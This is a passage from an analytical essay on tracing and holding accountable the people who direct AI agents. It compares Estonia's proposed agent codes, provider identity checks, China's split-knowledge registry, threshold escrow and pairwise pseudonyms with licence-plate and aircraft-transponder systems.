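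A criminal prosecution also requires a defendant. Many countries let courts convict companies, but a company that unknowingly carried out a customer's fraud usually lacked the intent that fraud requires. If Wayfare can't identify the customer, prosecutors may have nobody to charge. Even with a name, they would have to show that the account holder, rather than a colleague or a thief, gave the instruction.

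These are good reasons for somebody to know who directed the agent, but much weaker reasons for the hotel to know. Police and courts ask questions afterwards, and a company can enforce a ban when a customer signs up, before any agent contacts a hotel.

### What counterparties could learn

Flanagan gives several examples of errands that could expose an agent's user. Besides the flight to a secret job interview, she mentions someone with a disability who needs help with websites, a contractor looking for new work without telling current clients, and a person who wants affordable housing or wonders whether they can afford to retire. Someone observing the agent's dealings could learn the user's aim, their constraints, and which decisions they were willing to delegate.

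A person's spending limit is sensitive even when the purchase is routine. If the hotel in Lyon learns that Ruth will pay up to €120, it has little reason to offer her the room for €95.

The greater danger is an identifier that stays the same everywhere. Suppose Ruth's agent gives every service the code R-5519. It asks the hotel for a step-free room near a cancer clinic and searches a recruitment site for part-time jobs. Neither knows who R-5519 is, but the airline does, because it needs the name in her passport. A data broker that buys all three sets of records can use the airline's to link Ruth's name to the other two. The broker then knows that she may be ill and wants to work less, which her employer might pay to learn.

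Flanagan points out that data brokers already do this with web browsing. Ruth can delete her browser's cookies, but a code she needs in order to use services at all would be much harder to get rid of. Flanagan also warns that the information an agent gives to earn a service's trust could expose its user, even if the identifier describes only the software. For example, a credential that lists a spending cap, a home town and a clinic might fit just one person.

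A simple safeguard is to give each service a different code, as some personhood credentials do. This wouldn't help if the services also shared Ruth's email address or card number.

In 2026, the civil-liberties group EFF campaigned against New York's crawler bill, objecting to court orders that would identify the people who run bots without evidence of lawbreaking. The objection applies equally to people who direct agents. Under a similar rule for agents, a hotel that suspected a rival's employee of using one to check its prices could have her identified, even though checking prices is legal.

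A visible identifier exposes every user on every task, although investigators need a name in only a small share of cases. A record from which they can recover the name serves them about as well and spares everyone else most of that exposure.

### Estonia's agent code

Estonia's government wants the state to keep that record. On 17 June 2026, an advisory board that Prime Minister Kristen Michal had set up agreed that the country should create "AI ID codes". Michal said it must be clear who is acting for whom, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible (Government of Estonia, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, 2026). The codes would cover agents acting for people, companies and other organizations.

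Much of the original plan concerned authorization. People would no longer have to give an assistant access to all their data and services, but could limit it to viewing data, preparing a document, or making payments up to a set amount. CPO Magazine compared the code to a tracking number combined with a log of potentially harmful permissions, and noted that it would not give an agent a person's rights.

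The announcement left basic questions open. Gizmodo's *Estonia Is Giving AI Agents ‘Personal Identification Codes’* asked whether the rule would cover agents used in Estonia, developed by Estonian companies, or handling Estonian data. It found no explanation of how the government would enforce the scheme, and described the plan as far from settling who would be accountable for harm. Five days after the announcement, a government spokesman told the news agency EFE that much work remained before Estonia could issue a first code, according to ABC Color's *Estonia planea crear identificaciones digitales para agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

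By October, there was a draft law much narrower than the initial plan. *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), Daily Baltic's summary of reporting by the public broadcaster ERR, explains that the initial plan allowed companies to register agents and people to register several. Under the draft, only individuals could register, with one agent each, and the government would see how that worked before going further. A shared register would link each code to a person so that authorities could check whom an agent was acting for.

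Estonia's economy minister, Liina Vahtras, who used to run the country's e-Residency programme, allowed 12 days for consultation on a draft law on AI agents. Practitioners, state agencies and lawyers criticized the draft while other ministries kept quiet, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article in Деловые ведомости, a Russian-language business newspaper in Estonia. Daily Baltic reports that no ministry approved the draft by the deadline, and that the State Chancellery was the only government body that did. The ministries' silence isn't evidence that they shared the critics' reasons.

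The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and poorly prepared, warned that adopting it in that form could be dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it. Arne Ansper, a development manager there, told ERR that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. An agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, at a level comparable to the ID card or phone-based systems Estonians use.

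An example illustrates Ansper's worry. A man in Tallinn signs tax declarations and payments with a chip card and a PIN. He registers an agent and authorizes it to sign both, and its key sits in an ordinary file on his laptop. A thief who copies the file can now act for him without the card or the PIN, so his affairs are only as secure as that file. A narrow spending limit would contain the damage, which is why the permissions in the June plan matter at least as much as the code.

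Vahtras was responding to a different concern when she said that the codes would not give agents identities of their own. She said their purpose is to help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. This is useful because, if a service records that an agent submitted a form, the agent's user can dispute a mistake without having to prove that they didn't fill in the form themselves. But this only works if the agent uses its code, since an agent that logs in with its user's credentials would still look like the user.

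Restricting the scheme to one agent per person makes it easier to run, but has two drawbacks. First, if services see the code itself, all of a person's errands will carry the same identifier, whereas someone with several agents could keep medical appointments separate from job applications. Second, the scheme leaves out companies, whose names are the least private. Paula's actor, Leo, might register a personal code and use it for theatre business. The register would then lead authorities to him instead of the business that has to pay.

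*Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet went ahead anyway and approved a bill on 12 November to add the agent code to the Public Information Act. The bill's stated aims are to show whether a person or their agent acted, and to make agents' actions safe, controllable and traceable to a specific person, according to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026). Supporters called the plan a bold step, and critics called it a PR stunt. The bill needs a vote in parliament to become law.

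The code alone would probably do little to help trace serious crime. The October draft would make registration voluntary, and a fraudster has no reason to register. A hotel in Lyon also couldn't infer much from a missing code, because most of the agents it deals with will come from countries that don't issue codes.

### Identity checks by providers

The person's name could instead stay with a company that already has a reason to know it. Banks have long had to verify who their customers are, a duty called "know your customer" or KYC. For agents, this would work roughly as follows. Ruth shows Wayfare her passport when she opens an account. Wayfare checks it and gives her an ordinary login. When her agent contacts the hotel, the request carries Wayfare's signature and an instance ID, but nothing about Ruth. If the booking turns out to be fraudulent, the hotel gives Wayfare the instance ID,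 and Wayfare can look up whose agent it was.

Model providers can check their own customers too. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organizations to show a government-issued ID before using some of its most advanced models through its API. Each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, so a customer who lost access couldn't use the same passport to verify ten new accounts, but could pay other people to lend theirs.

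This check identifies someone at Wayfare, not Ruth. OpenAI knows her only as a code, unless she uses ChatGPT directly, in which case OpenAI is the deployer and could check her itself. At Paula's theatre, a check on the account holder would identify Denis. To trace the agent's actions to Leo, Wayfare has to verify Denis, and the theatre has to give each employee a separate login, because even a thorough passport check achieves little if employees share a password.

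When someone runs an open-weight model on rented chips, there may be no model provider that can identify them, so identity checks by the cloud company are useful. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Checks by model providers and cloud companies don't cover a person who runs an open-weight model on a computer at home.

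Agents also make identity checks harder. Philipp Pointner of Jumio, a company that sells identity verification, told CPO Magazine that KYC is under strain because assistants can now open accounts for people. A company that receives such an application has to establish both who the customer is and whether she authorized the agent to apply. Otherwise a thief's agent could open an account with a genuine scan of Ruth's passport. For this one step, it would be sensible to require Ruth to confirm in person or with a device the agent can't use.

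A lighter check would prove only that some human is responsible. CPO Magazine mentions a toolkit from World (formerly Worldcoin), a project associated with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that lets agents prove a human manages them before they access a platform. Like other proofs of personhood, it does not give prosecutors that person's name.

Provider checks protect Ruth from the hotel but expose her more to Wayfare, which would hold her passport alongside everything she has asked its agent to do. A single break-in could reveal both. Wayfare can reduce this danger by paying a specialist to check the passport and return only a reference number. A thief would then have to break into two companies to connect her name to her requests. This is close to identity escrow, in which third parties hold the name and release it only under set conditions.

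The level of checking should also depend on what the agent can do. A working payment card is enough to let someone use an agent to book one hotel room. It is reasonable to ask for a passport before giving someone an agent that can search for security flaws or send money to thousands of strangers. Requiring a passport from every user would exclude people who don't have one and add little safety.

Under Estonia's plan, authorities could consult the register directly, whereas under provider checks they would have to ask a company, which might insist on a court order. Having to ask would slow urgent investigations, but it would also make it harder for an official to look up a political opponent's agent out of curiosity. This protection depends on the courts and the company being able to refuse the government. In a country where neither can, a company's record of everyone's agents is nearly as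 dangerous as a government register.

Keeping names within one company only partly solves the problem of the returning scammer. He can show the same genuine passport to Wayfare's rival, which doesn't know that Wayfare banned him. The two companies could share a list of banned customers, perhaps as hashed passport numbers. As with hashed email addresses, someone could recover the numbers by guessing, unless the companies also used a secret key. A mistaken entry would be worse than a mistaken ban by one company, since it could shut someone out of every agent service. Companies that share such a list should limit it to serious abuse, let entries expire, and tell people how to appeal.

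## Pseudonyms that can be reached and resolved

A list of banned customers could use codes instead of passport numbers. If the rental scammer had a code that he couldn't easily replace, Wayfare could list it, and its rivals could turn him away without learning his name. A hotel could use the same kind of code to complain about an agent, block it, and, if the money never arrived, ask a court who was behind it.

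An accountable pseudonym is a code that hides who is behind an agent but lets other people contact them, penalize them and, under set conditions, learn their name. Many codes only hide the person's identity. Suppose Ruth's agent shows the hotel in Lyon the code K-4471. Five tests would show whether the code makes her accountable.

| Condition | Test | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages reach someone able to act | Send a complaint at three in the morning and ask the recipient to stop a test agent | The agent keeps booking while the complaint sits in an inbox |
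| The code stays the same within a stated scope, such as one hotel or one year | Make two bookings within that scope and compare the codes | Every offence looks like a first offence |
| Someone can revoke the code | Revoke a test code and time how long services go on accepting it | The hotel can refuse the agent, but every other service has to find out for itself |
| A replacement is costly | Try to get a new code the day after losing the old one | A ban costs the abuser a few minutes |
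| The code leads to a legal person under a set procedure | Try to trace a volunteer, once with a valid court order and once without | With no trace, a blocked fraudster keeps the money; with no procedure, anyone can get Ruth's name |

How hard it should be to replace a code depends on how fast someone revokes the old one. If a fraudster can take €300 before the hotel blocks him, and a new code costs €2, he is €298 ahead and will do it again. The obstacle doesn't have to be a fee, which would weigh most on poorer users. A face check that each person can pass only once is no burden for Ruth but is a serious obstacle for someone who needs fifty codes.

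*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* argues that victims have no legal remedy without a procedure for finding the legal person. It says the procedure must work when someone lawfully uses it and must not be open to everyone. The procedure must also identify one particular person. A 70% match with one of Wayfare's customers would give the hotel reason to suspect that customer, but not enough to sue them.

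OpenAI's safety identifier passes some of these tests, since OpenAI can block it and Wayfare can look up the account. It fails the test of being hard to replace, because a user needs only a new email address to get a new identifier.

### A different code for every service

The August 2026 workshop that produced the agent bill of materials also designed a pseudonym. Hadfield and colleagues call it a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. In login systems, "pairwise" means that each pair of user and service has its own code, so the hotel would know Ruth's agent as K-4471 and a clinic would know it by an unrelated code. A booking would go roughly like this:

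1. Ruth registers her agent with a third-party registry, which records her as its principal and issues a code.
2. The agent shows the code when it asks for a room.
3. The hotel decides how much to check. It can ignore the code, confirm only that it exists, or ask for particular items from the agent's profile, such as what the agent may do and who approved it.
4. If the agent causes harm, the hotel takes its case to the registry. A neutral third party may hold the name in escrow, and releases all or part of the record only under due process of law.

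Hadfield and colleagues don't specify how the registry would produce the codes. A common method is a keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the calculation:

code = H(secret key, Ruth, hotel)

Ruth's code at the hotel never changes, so the hotel recognizes a returning customer. Her code at the clinic is unrelated. An outsider who guesses Ruth's name can't calculate her code without the key, as they could if it were a plain hash of her name.

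The second input could be Ruth or her agent. If it is Ruth, all her agents show the hotel the same code, so a ban covers all of them. If it is the agent, Ruth can get around a ban by registering another agent, which gets a new code. Hadfield and colleagues describe the agent as the party that registers, so the registry would need an extra rule to stop people from evading bans this way. They also want the system to keep track of agents that people fork, clone or merge. If two people merge their agents, the code would have to be traceable to both people.

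The checks are optional so that small transactions stay easy. Hadfield and colleagues compare them to the ID rules for people, who need ID to open a bank account but not to pay cash. A hotel could reasonably ignore the code when an agent asks for a price, but it should at least confirm the code before accepting a booking, because an invented code would leave the hotel with nothing to trace.

Confirming codes creates its own privacy problem. If every hotel, clinic and airline asks the registry about each visit, the registry ends up with a record of Ruth's errands. Instead, the registry could sign a statement that K-4471 is valid until midnight, and the agent could carry it. The hotel would check the signature with the registry's public key, so the registry would have no record of the visit. But if the registry revoked the code at noon, the hotel might still accept it until midnight.

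Hadfield and colleagues think that industry could start without new legislation or a new government body, because existing and proposed standards already cover most of the technical parts. This is plausible for issuing codes, but resolving them is harder because a registry in one country will get demands from courts in others, and they don't specify whose orders it would obey. The night porter wants someone to stop the agent, which takes more than the licence-plate style of lookup that the workshop had in mind, so the registry should also forward urgent messages to the deployer.

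### Blocking one user of a shared agent

Thousands of people may use the same hosted agent, and its signature identifies only the company that operates it. If one of them abuses a website, the website can block all of them or put up with the abuse. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) treats this as a problem of intermediaries, which hide users from the sites they visit. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the post sets out a four-level scale of user identity and a rule called the Intermediation Principle. Under this rule, a website should be able to recognize, serve and hold accountable a person who sends an agent, as if that person had visited directly.

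The post also announces a coalition to take the matter to standards bodies, but doesn't name its members. Cloudflare offers its customers a hashed user ID. When someone logs in to a website that has turned on the feature, Cloudflare, which handles the site's traffic, converts the username into an opaque code. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* specifies that the code is unique to one "zone", roughly one website's domain. The same username produces the same code on every visit to the hotel's site, but a different one at the airline's. According to Lee's *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, Cloudflare doesn't log or store the username for this service.

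The hotel's staff can look up the locations, devices and browsers an account has used. They can then write a rule that blocks the account or requires it to pass an extra check, without affecting other users of the same agent.

A website can therefore block the hashed user ID, but a court can't resolve it to a legal person through Cloudflare. The documentation describes no procedure for doing so. The hotel may be able to match the code to an account in its own records, which may include a name and a card number. If the account holder signed up with a throwaway email address and never paid, the hotel can't trace the code any further. The code also doesn't give the porter a way to reach the agent's deployer.

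It does better at making identities hard to replace. Lee argues that attackers can switch IP addresses effortlessly, but that having to keep creating believable accounts slows them down, especially if the website also rejects disposable email addresses. But attackers can also take over accounts that already look believable. Lee cites an earlier finding that 41% of logins across Cloudflare's network used leaked credentials. If the hotel blocks a stolen account, it also blocks the account's rightful owner.

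The method has two further gaps for agents. An agent that reads prices without logging in has no username to hash, so it gets no code. An agent that logs in with Ruth's username gets the same code as Ruth, so blocking the code would lock her out too. A rule based on both the code and the agent's signature could block the agent and still let her in.

### Two agencies with half a record each

China's national identity layer for agents can resolve a pseudonym to a person, but it divides the information needed to do so between two government agencies. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* calls this split-knowledge binding. The Ministry of Public Security knows who each person is, and the State Information Center, a public institution attached to the national economic planning agency, knows which agents belong to the same person. Their databases have only a reference number in common, so neither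 can link a person to their agents alone.

Consider a shopkeeper in Chengdu who wants an agent to order her stock. She would register it as follows:

1. She opens the State Information Center's app, which redirects her to the ministry's identity service. The ministry scans her face and checks that she is a live person.
2. The ministry sends the Center a confirmation and a reference number, but no name. The number is always the same for this person at the Center and different at any other service that uses the ministry's checks.
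3. The Center gives her a digital identifier. She can use it for all her agents without another face scan.
4. She installs the Center's connector on her own computer and registers the agent's public key. The Center issues a credential that links the key to her identifier, while the private key stays with the agent.
5. When the agent contacts a supplier that requires accountability, it uses the credential to generate a fresh proof. The supplier learns that a verified person or organization is behind the agent, but not which one, and keeps the proof.

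Companies register in a similar way, except that the state's register of organizations takes the ministry's place.

If the agent cheats the supplier, the supplier can't look up the shopkeeper and has to start a legal process. A legal authority first compels the State Information Center to hand over the agent's reference number, then compels the ministry to match that number to a name. During the trace, only the authority learns which name belongs to the agent.

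This improves on a single register that links codes to names, such as the one in Estonia's October draft. The ministry's database contains names and the Center's contains agents, so a thief who copies one database, or a corrupt official at one agency, can't match agents to names with that alone. Neither the supplier nor any other business has names to sell or leak.

The paper concedes that the improvement disappears if one authority can command both agencies, and that Chinese authorities can lawfully command both. The agencies are supposed to refuse a request that lacks a valid legal instrument, but the software doesn't enforce this. The system doesn't notify people when a trace identifies them. The paper argues that two separate demands at least leave records in two places, but no oversight body can currently combine those records to review whole traces. The paper lists such a body among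 the reforms the system needs.

The system would do little for the night porter. Each agent has a public address that looks like an email address, but it leads to the agent's own software, so a complaint about a malfunctioning agent might reach only that agent. The State Information Center can cut off all of one person's agents without knowing the person's name, and services that check proofs will reject them at the next call. The center is supposed to do this only when an authorized government agency formally requests it, which could take far too long to stop a runaway booking. A cutoff could also take away every agent the shopkeeper's business depends on. The paper does not say which agencies may request one or how she could appeal.

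Replacing a pseudonym is easy after a ban by a supplier but hard after a ban by the Center. If a supplier bans the shopkeeper's agent, she can register a new one without another face scan, and the supplier won't know that she is the same customer. To escape a ban by the Center, she would need another person to pass the face scan for her. She could pay someone to do this, and that person could then register any number of agents for her.

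The July 2026 version of the paper describes a system that its developers were testing internally and planned to launch publicly in the third quarter of the year. The paper therefore contains no evidence from live use. Registration was voluntary at the time. Staff of three institutions involved in the system helped write the paper, so it isn't an independent assessment, but they committed to reporting unfavourable results after the launch. They also warned that a low number of traces could mean the system deters abuse or merely that few people use it.

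### Who has to cooperate in a trace

Threshold cryptography keeps the halves apart with mathematics rather than the rules the Chinese system relies on. A registry would encrypt Ruth's name and divide the decryption key among n holders. Any k of them could decrypt the name together, but k − 1 could learn nothing from their shares.

For k = 2, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If the key is 7, the line could be y = 7 + 3x. A court receives the point (1, 10), a data-protection authority receives (2, 13), and a civil-liberties group receives (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key. One holder alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. For k = 3, a parabola replaces the line. Real schemes use very large whole numbers and can let the holders jointly decrypt one record without any of them seeing the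 full key.

Requiring three of five holders to cooperate, rather than both of two, can make legitimate traces much more reliable and abuse slightly harder. Suppose each holder is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the others. Both of two holders are then available 81% of the time, while at least three of five are available 99.1% of the time. If each holder also has an independent 10% chance of giving in to an improper request, such a request succeeds 1% of the time with the pair and about 0.9% of the time with the five.

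But these figures assume the holders act independently. If one government appoints all five and can order them to cooperate, five are no better than two. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* accepts that threshold cryptography protects better against abuse, but argues that in practice the holders would be state appointees. It also cites the work of managing, replacing and recovering keys across a whole country. China's system uses an anonymous mode that the ministry's identity service already offered, and a threshold scheme would have required rebuilding that service.

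The argument about state appointees is weaker for a private registry like the workshop's, which could choose holders in several countries. No single government could then force a trace. But foreign holders could also block a trace that a fair court had ordered.

Ruth could also control her own credentials. The EU's digital identity wallets let people choose which facts to reveal in each transaction, so nobody has to hold her name in escrow. This protects her from a prying registry and, to some extent, from a prying state. It fails against a fraudster, who will choose to reveal nothing. It also works poorly for agents that make thousands of decisions, since nobody wants to approve each disclosure.

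A related idea lets one website vouch for a customer at another. *Building an open Agentic Internet*, by Galilee, Papper and Galloni, describes Private Access Control Tokens, which Cloudflare announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A shop that knows Ruth from her purchases could issue a token, and her agent could present it to the hotel without revealing who she is. The token might get the agent past the hotel's bot filter, but the hotel would still have no one to bill.

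### When escrow is justified

Courts in many countries use a proportionality test to decide whether a measure that limits rights is acceptable. They ask whether the measure has a proper purpose, whether it serves that purpose, whether something less intrusive would be enough, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* applies this test to the choice between state escrow, threshold cryptography and credentials that users control.

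The same four questions can help decide whether a single trace is justified. Suppose Ruth's agent books a €120 room and her card payment fails. The hotel has a proper purpose, and her name would help it collect the money. But Wayfare can send her the bill without naming her to the hotel, so a trace is unnecessary. Now suppose someone's agent has taken deposits from 200 people for flats that don't exist, and Wayfare's records lead only to a throwaway email address. No milder measure will recover the money, and opening the escrow seems justified.

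The paper's choice of system depends on whether people have more to fear from companies or from the state. It favours escrow, which keeps names away from all companies, if companies are the greater danger, and credentials that users control if the state is. The legal stakes and the quality of the courts can change that choice. Where judges can't restrain the authority that does the tracing, the paper's advice is "do not deploy escrow here."

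The paper then declines to judge whether China meets this condition, on the grounds that the question needs legal analysis beyond its authors' expertise. That is reasonable for engineers, but the defence of their system depends on the answer. The framework also doesn't account well for differences within a country. The Chengdu shopkeeper may worry mostly about suppliers exploiting her data, while a journalist in the same street worries about the police. Letting people choose their system would help the journalist, but a fraudster would also choose the one that courts can't open. A better compromise would be to require escrow only when agents spend other people's money or can cause serious harm.

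The paper predicts that countries with strong courts will have to refuse tracing requests from countries without them, unless the requests meet their own standards, and that the market for agents will split between these two groups of countries. If so, the hotel in Lyon may receive codes that a foreign authority can resolve but a French court can't. The hotel couldn't use such a code to trace anyone, so it would be wise to ask for a deposit.

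### One campaign across fifty services

Separate codes protect Ruth because the hotel and the clinic can't match their records about her, but they protect a fraudster in the same way. Suppose someone's agent submits five false refund claims to each of fifty hotels. Each hotel sees five claims from one code, which might just come from an unhappy customer, and nobody sees that one person made all 250.

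A code that was the same everywhere would expose the campaign at once. China's design comes close, because an agent keeps the same public address across services. Services that share records can build a profile of each agent without learning a name. The paper acknowledges that the profile may be revealing enough by itself, for instance if the agent books one household's appointments. Hotels could use shared records to catch the fraudster, but they could also see Ruth comparing prices. The fraudster could also register fifty agents, and then only the State Information Center could tell that they belonged to the same person.

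With separate codes, several parties could still connect the claims.

| Who | How | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The hotels | Compare card numbers, email addresses and the wording of claims | Honest guests' details circulate as well, and a careful fraudster varies all three |
| The deployer | Search its own logs | Little new exposure, but it misses agents that run elsewhere |
| The registry | Use its secret key to find which codes belong to one person | It could follow any user, and so could a thief with the key and the register |
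| Several key holders together | Compare codes jointly under a threshold scheme | Slower and more expensive, but no single holder can follow anyone |

Companies that handle traffic for many websites are also well placed to link accounts to the same person. Cloudflare's *Introducing Ephemeral IDs* describes short-lived codes that help a website notice when one person creates hundreds of fake accounts from changing IP addresses. Cloudflare also creates the hashed user IDs for many sites, so it could presumably work out which of them came from the same username, though its customers rely on it not to.

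sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a summary of a Cloudflare post, describes the underlying difficulty as a trilemma: a system that limits how much each visitor can do can be only two of decentralized, anonymous and accountable. The refund campaign illustrates this well. To count claims across fifty hotels without naming anyone, somebody has to be able to connect the codes, and that ability is a form of central power.

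The registry could use this power narrowly, connecting codes only after a hotel with evidence of abuse reported one. It would then check whether other hotels had reported the same person. If three unrelated hotels had, it would suspend the person's codes and preserve the records, without telling the hotels who the person was. It would delete isolated reports after a few months. These checks would never involve Ruth's visits to the clinic, because the clinic would have nothing to report.

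A simple calculation suggests that three reports is a sensible threshold. Suppose one honest booking in a thousand leads to a mistaken report, and a million customers each book ten hotels in the period over which reports are counted. If mistakes are independent, about 45 of those customers would receive two or more mistaken reports, and probably none would receive three. A fraudster who targets fifty hotels would exceed three reports almost immediately.

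Mistakes aren't always independent, though. A bug in Wayfare's software could make one honest customer's agent misbehave at a dozen hotels in one night, so a person should review the reports before any long suspension. Hotels could also invent reports to get rid of a critic, so the registry should count a chain of fifty hotels as one source and penalize false reports.

This method works only if some services notice something is wrong. A person who wanted the materials for a biological weapon might have an agent split the order among fifty suppliers so no single purchase looked suspicious. None of the suppliers would file a report, and the registry would have nothing to compare.

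For goods like these, separate codes are the wrong choice. Suppliers of synthetic DNA, for example, could all require each customer to use the same code with every supplier, while hotels and clinics kept using separate ones. The suppliers, or a screening body working for them, could then add up each customer's orders without knowing the customer's name. Laboratories would lose some commercial secrecy, because rivals might learn from their purchasing patterns. But this affects a small group of buyers, mostly organizations, and Ruth's hotel bookings would stay as private as before.

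## Licence plates, aircraft transponders and domain names

Codes that don't show a name but can be traced to one were in use long before AI agents. Anyone can read a car's licence plate, but few people can find out who owns the car. Aircraft broadcast a code by radio, and most websites have a registered domain name. The people who run these systems have had to deal with cheating and decide what the code identifies, what the public sees, and who can look up the rest and on what grounds.

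| | Licence plate (US) | Aircraft address (US) | Domain name |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it identify? | The car, and through the register its owner | The aircraft, and through the register its owner | A web address, and through the registrar whoever registered it |
| What does the public see? | The number | The address and the aircraft's position, and often the owner's name | The name and the registrar, and sometimes a company's details |
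| Who can look up the rest? | Public agencies, insurers, people preparing a lawsuit and others | The aviation regulator and other public bodies | Anyone who persuades the registrar |
| On what grounds? | One of 14 permitted uses | An official need | A legitimate interest |
| How do people cheat? | They copy or swap plates | They broadcast a false address | They give false details or hide behind a proxy |

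### The car, the owner and the driver

If Ruth lends her car to a cousin who speeds, the plate in the camera's photograph identifies Ruth rather than the driver. Many countries therefore require the owner by law to pay the fine or say who was driving. A similar rule could work for agents. Wayfare would be responsible for a runaway booking unless it could show a court which customer had ordered it, so it would have a strong reason to keep good logs.

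In the United States, the Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 limits who can get a vehicle owner's name. The Act, part of Title 18 of the United States Code, bars state motor vehicle departments from knowingly releasing personal information from their records except for 14 permitted uses. Government agencies can use the records to carry out their functions, insurers can use them to investigate claims, and people preparing a lawsuit can use them to find out whom to sue. Licensed private investigators can obtain them for any of the permitted uses.

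Hardly any of these uses requires a court order. The Act instead deters misuse by making it illegal to lie to get the information and by requiring most recipients who pass it on to keep a record for five years of who received it and why. The hotel in Lyon could meet this standard by saying that it was preparing to sue over an unpaid €120, whereas under a proportionality test it would have had to send the bill through Wayfare. But a loose rule does limited harm as long as a lookup reveals only a name and address.

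### Cameras that read every plate

Cameras that read plates automatically have made plate numbers far more revealing. London had 1,666 of these cameras in 2016, according to *Privacy for license plates*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork. Norfolk, Virginia, has nearly 200, which record when and where each car passes, and the city keeps the data for weeks, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. If each camera records 5,000 cars a day, Norfolk collects about a million sightings a day. An officer writing down a plate every ten seconds would need about 350 eight-hour shifts to record that many.

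Police forces can also search one another's sightings. In an Oklahoma case, a sheriff's deputy looked up a car in a shared database, apparently only because it had a California plate. The search returned a month of the car's locations, including more than fifty sightings in several states. Judge Sara Hill threw out the evidence in October 2026. Flock, which makes the cameras, expects a higher court to overturn the ruling, according to Constantin (2026), in *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*.

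The deputy didn't need the owner's name to learn all this, so limits on name lookups would have made no difference. A list of the places where a car spends the night can also come close to revealing the owner's name.

Courts disagree about whether such searches are lawful without a warrant. In November, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, refused to exclude evidence from a plate database and found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. He relied on an older principle that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). Another federal judge had already upheld Norfolk's cameras in January. That case is now before an appeals court, where the ACLU has filed a brief against the city (ACLU, 2026, *Schmidt v. Norfolk*).

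Lewis's principle fits a single sighting, because a neighbour could have seen the same car from the pavement. It fits a month of sightings much less well, because no neighbour could have followed the car through several states. Whatever the constitutional answer, searching a month of sightings needs stronger safeguards than looking up one. People with access do abuse it. Officers across the country face charges for misusing Flock's system, according to *When Cops Misuse Flock Cameras* (2026) by DeFlock The USA, a group that campaigns against the cameras.

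### A plate that changes

Educated Guesswork works out how a plate could resist mass tracking and still let the police trace a car. A small screen would replace the metal plate. Each car would have a fixed registration number, which the screen would never show, and a secret key. Every minute or so the screen would display three new values:

1. the registration number, encrypted so that only the authorities can read it;
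2. the car's secret key, encrypted in the same way;
3. a number calculated from the secret key and the time.

The police would decrypt the first value to identify a car. To follow it, they would also decrypt the second, which would let them calculate the third value for any later minute and search for it. Everyone else would see numbers that look unrelated. If each step needed a different key, a judge could let the police identify a car without letting them follow it.

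The trouble is that no witness could remember values this long. Educated Guesswork therefore considers showing only a shortened version of the third value, but short codes collide. With 32 possible symbols in each position, there are about 34 billion seven-character codes. California has about 30 million cars, so the expected number of pairs showing the same code at the same time is

(30 million)² ÷ (2 × 34 billion) ≈ 13,000

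Twelve characters would make even one such pair unlikely, but they are hard to memorize as a car drives away.

Agents don't have this difficulty, because software reads their identifiers. Ruth's agent could send all three values at full length with each request. Investigators could then trace one booking or, with further permission, follow one suspicious agent from site to site. A data broker who bought the same records couldn't use the identifier to link them. The hotel couldn't recognize a returning customer either, unless the agent also showed it a code specific to that hotel.

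A changing plate wouldn't prevent cheating. Drivers can already swap between several real plates, and a criminal can clone one by copying the number of a similar car, whose owner then receives the fines. Educated Guesswork accepts this because it assumes most people don't work very hard to cheat. That may be true of motorists, who have little to gain, but some people who misuse agents have a lot to gain.

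### Aircraft that announce themselves

An aircraft has two public codes. One is the tail number painted on the outside. The public register of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, links this number to an owner. The other is a 24-bit address. According to a Department of Transportation privacy assessment, a system called ADS-B Out broadcasts this address and the aircraft's flight identification to any suitable receiver within line of sight. The aircraft also broadcasts its position so that controllers and other pilots know where it is.

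These codes help with safety as well as with finding owners. Chan and colleagues point out that a tail number links an aircraft to its maintenance and incident records, which regulators and operators can use to judge whether it is safe, regardless of who owns it. Listing past incidents in an agent's ID would help people judge the agent's safety in the same way.

But anyone with a cheap receiver can collect the broadcasts, and websites combine them into live maps. The NBAA (2022), which represents business aviation, notes that these trackers get the addresses from the broadcasts themselves, not from the FAA. The FAA therefore can't protect owners just by restricting its own data feed. If a company's jet flies three times in a month to a small town where a competitor has its head office, investors who follow the map may guess that a takeover is coming.

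The FAA responded by letting owners change the broadcast code. Under its privacy address programme, an owner can get a temporary address that the public register doesn't link to them. According to the FAA's *ADS-B Privacy*, the programme covers US-registered aircraft that fly in US-managed airspace and use a third party's call sign. The call-sign condition makes sense because a new address wouldn't hide the aircraft's identity if it still broadcast its tail number as its flight identification.

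In December 2024 the FAA set the interval between requests for a new address at 20 days. It also exempted participants' information from freedom-of-information requests, according to *FAA Updates ADS-B Privacy ICAO Address Program* (2024) from AIN, an aviation news service. AIN adds that the programme makes it harder for people outside the US government to tell quickly whose aircraft they are seeing, but doesn't prevent anyone from tracking an aircraft's position.

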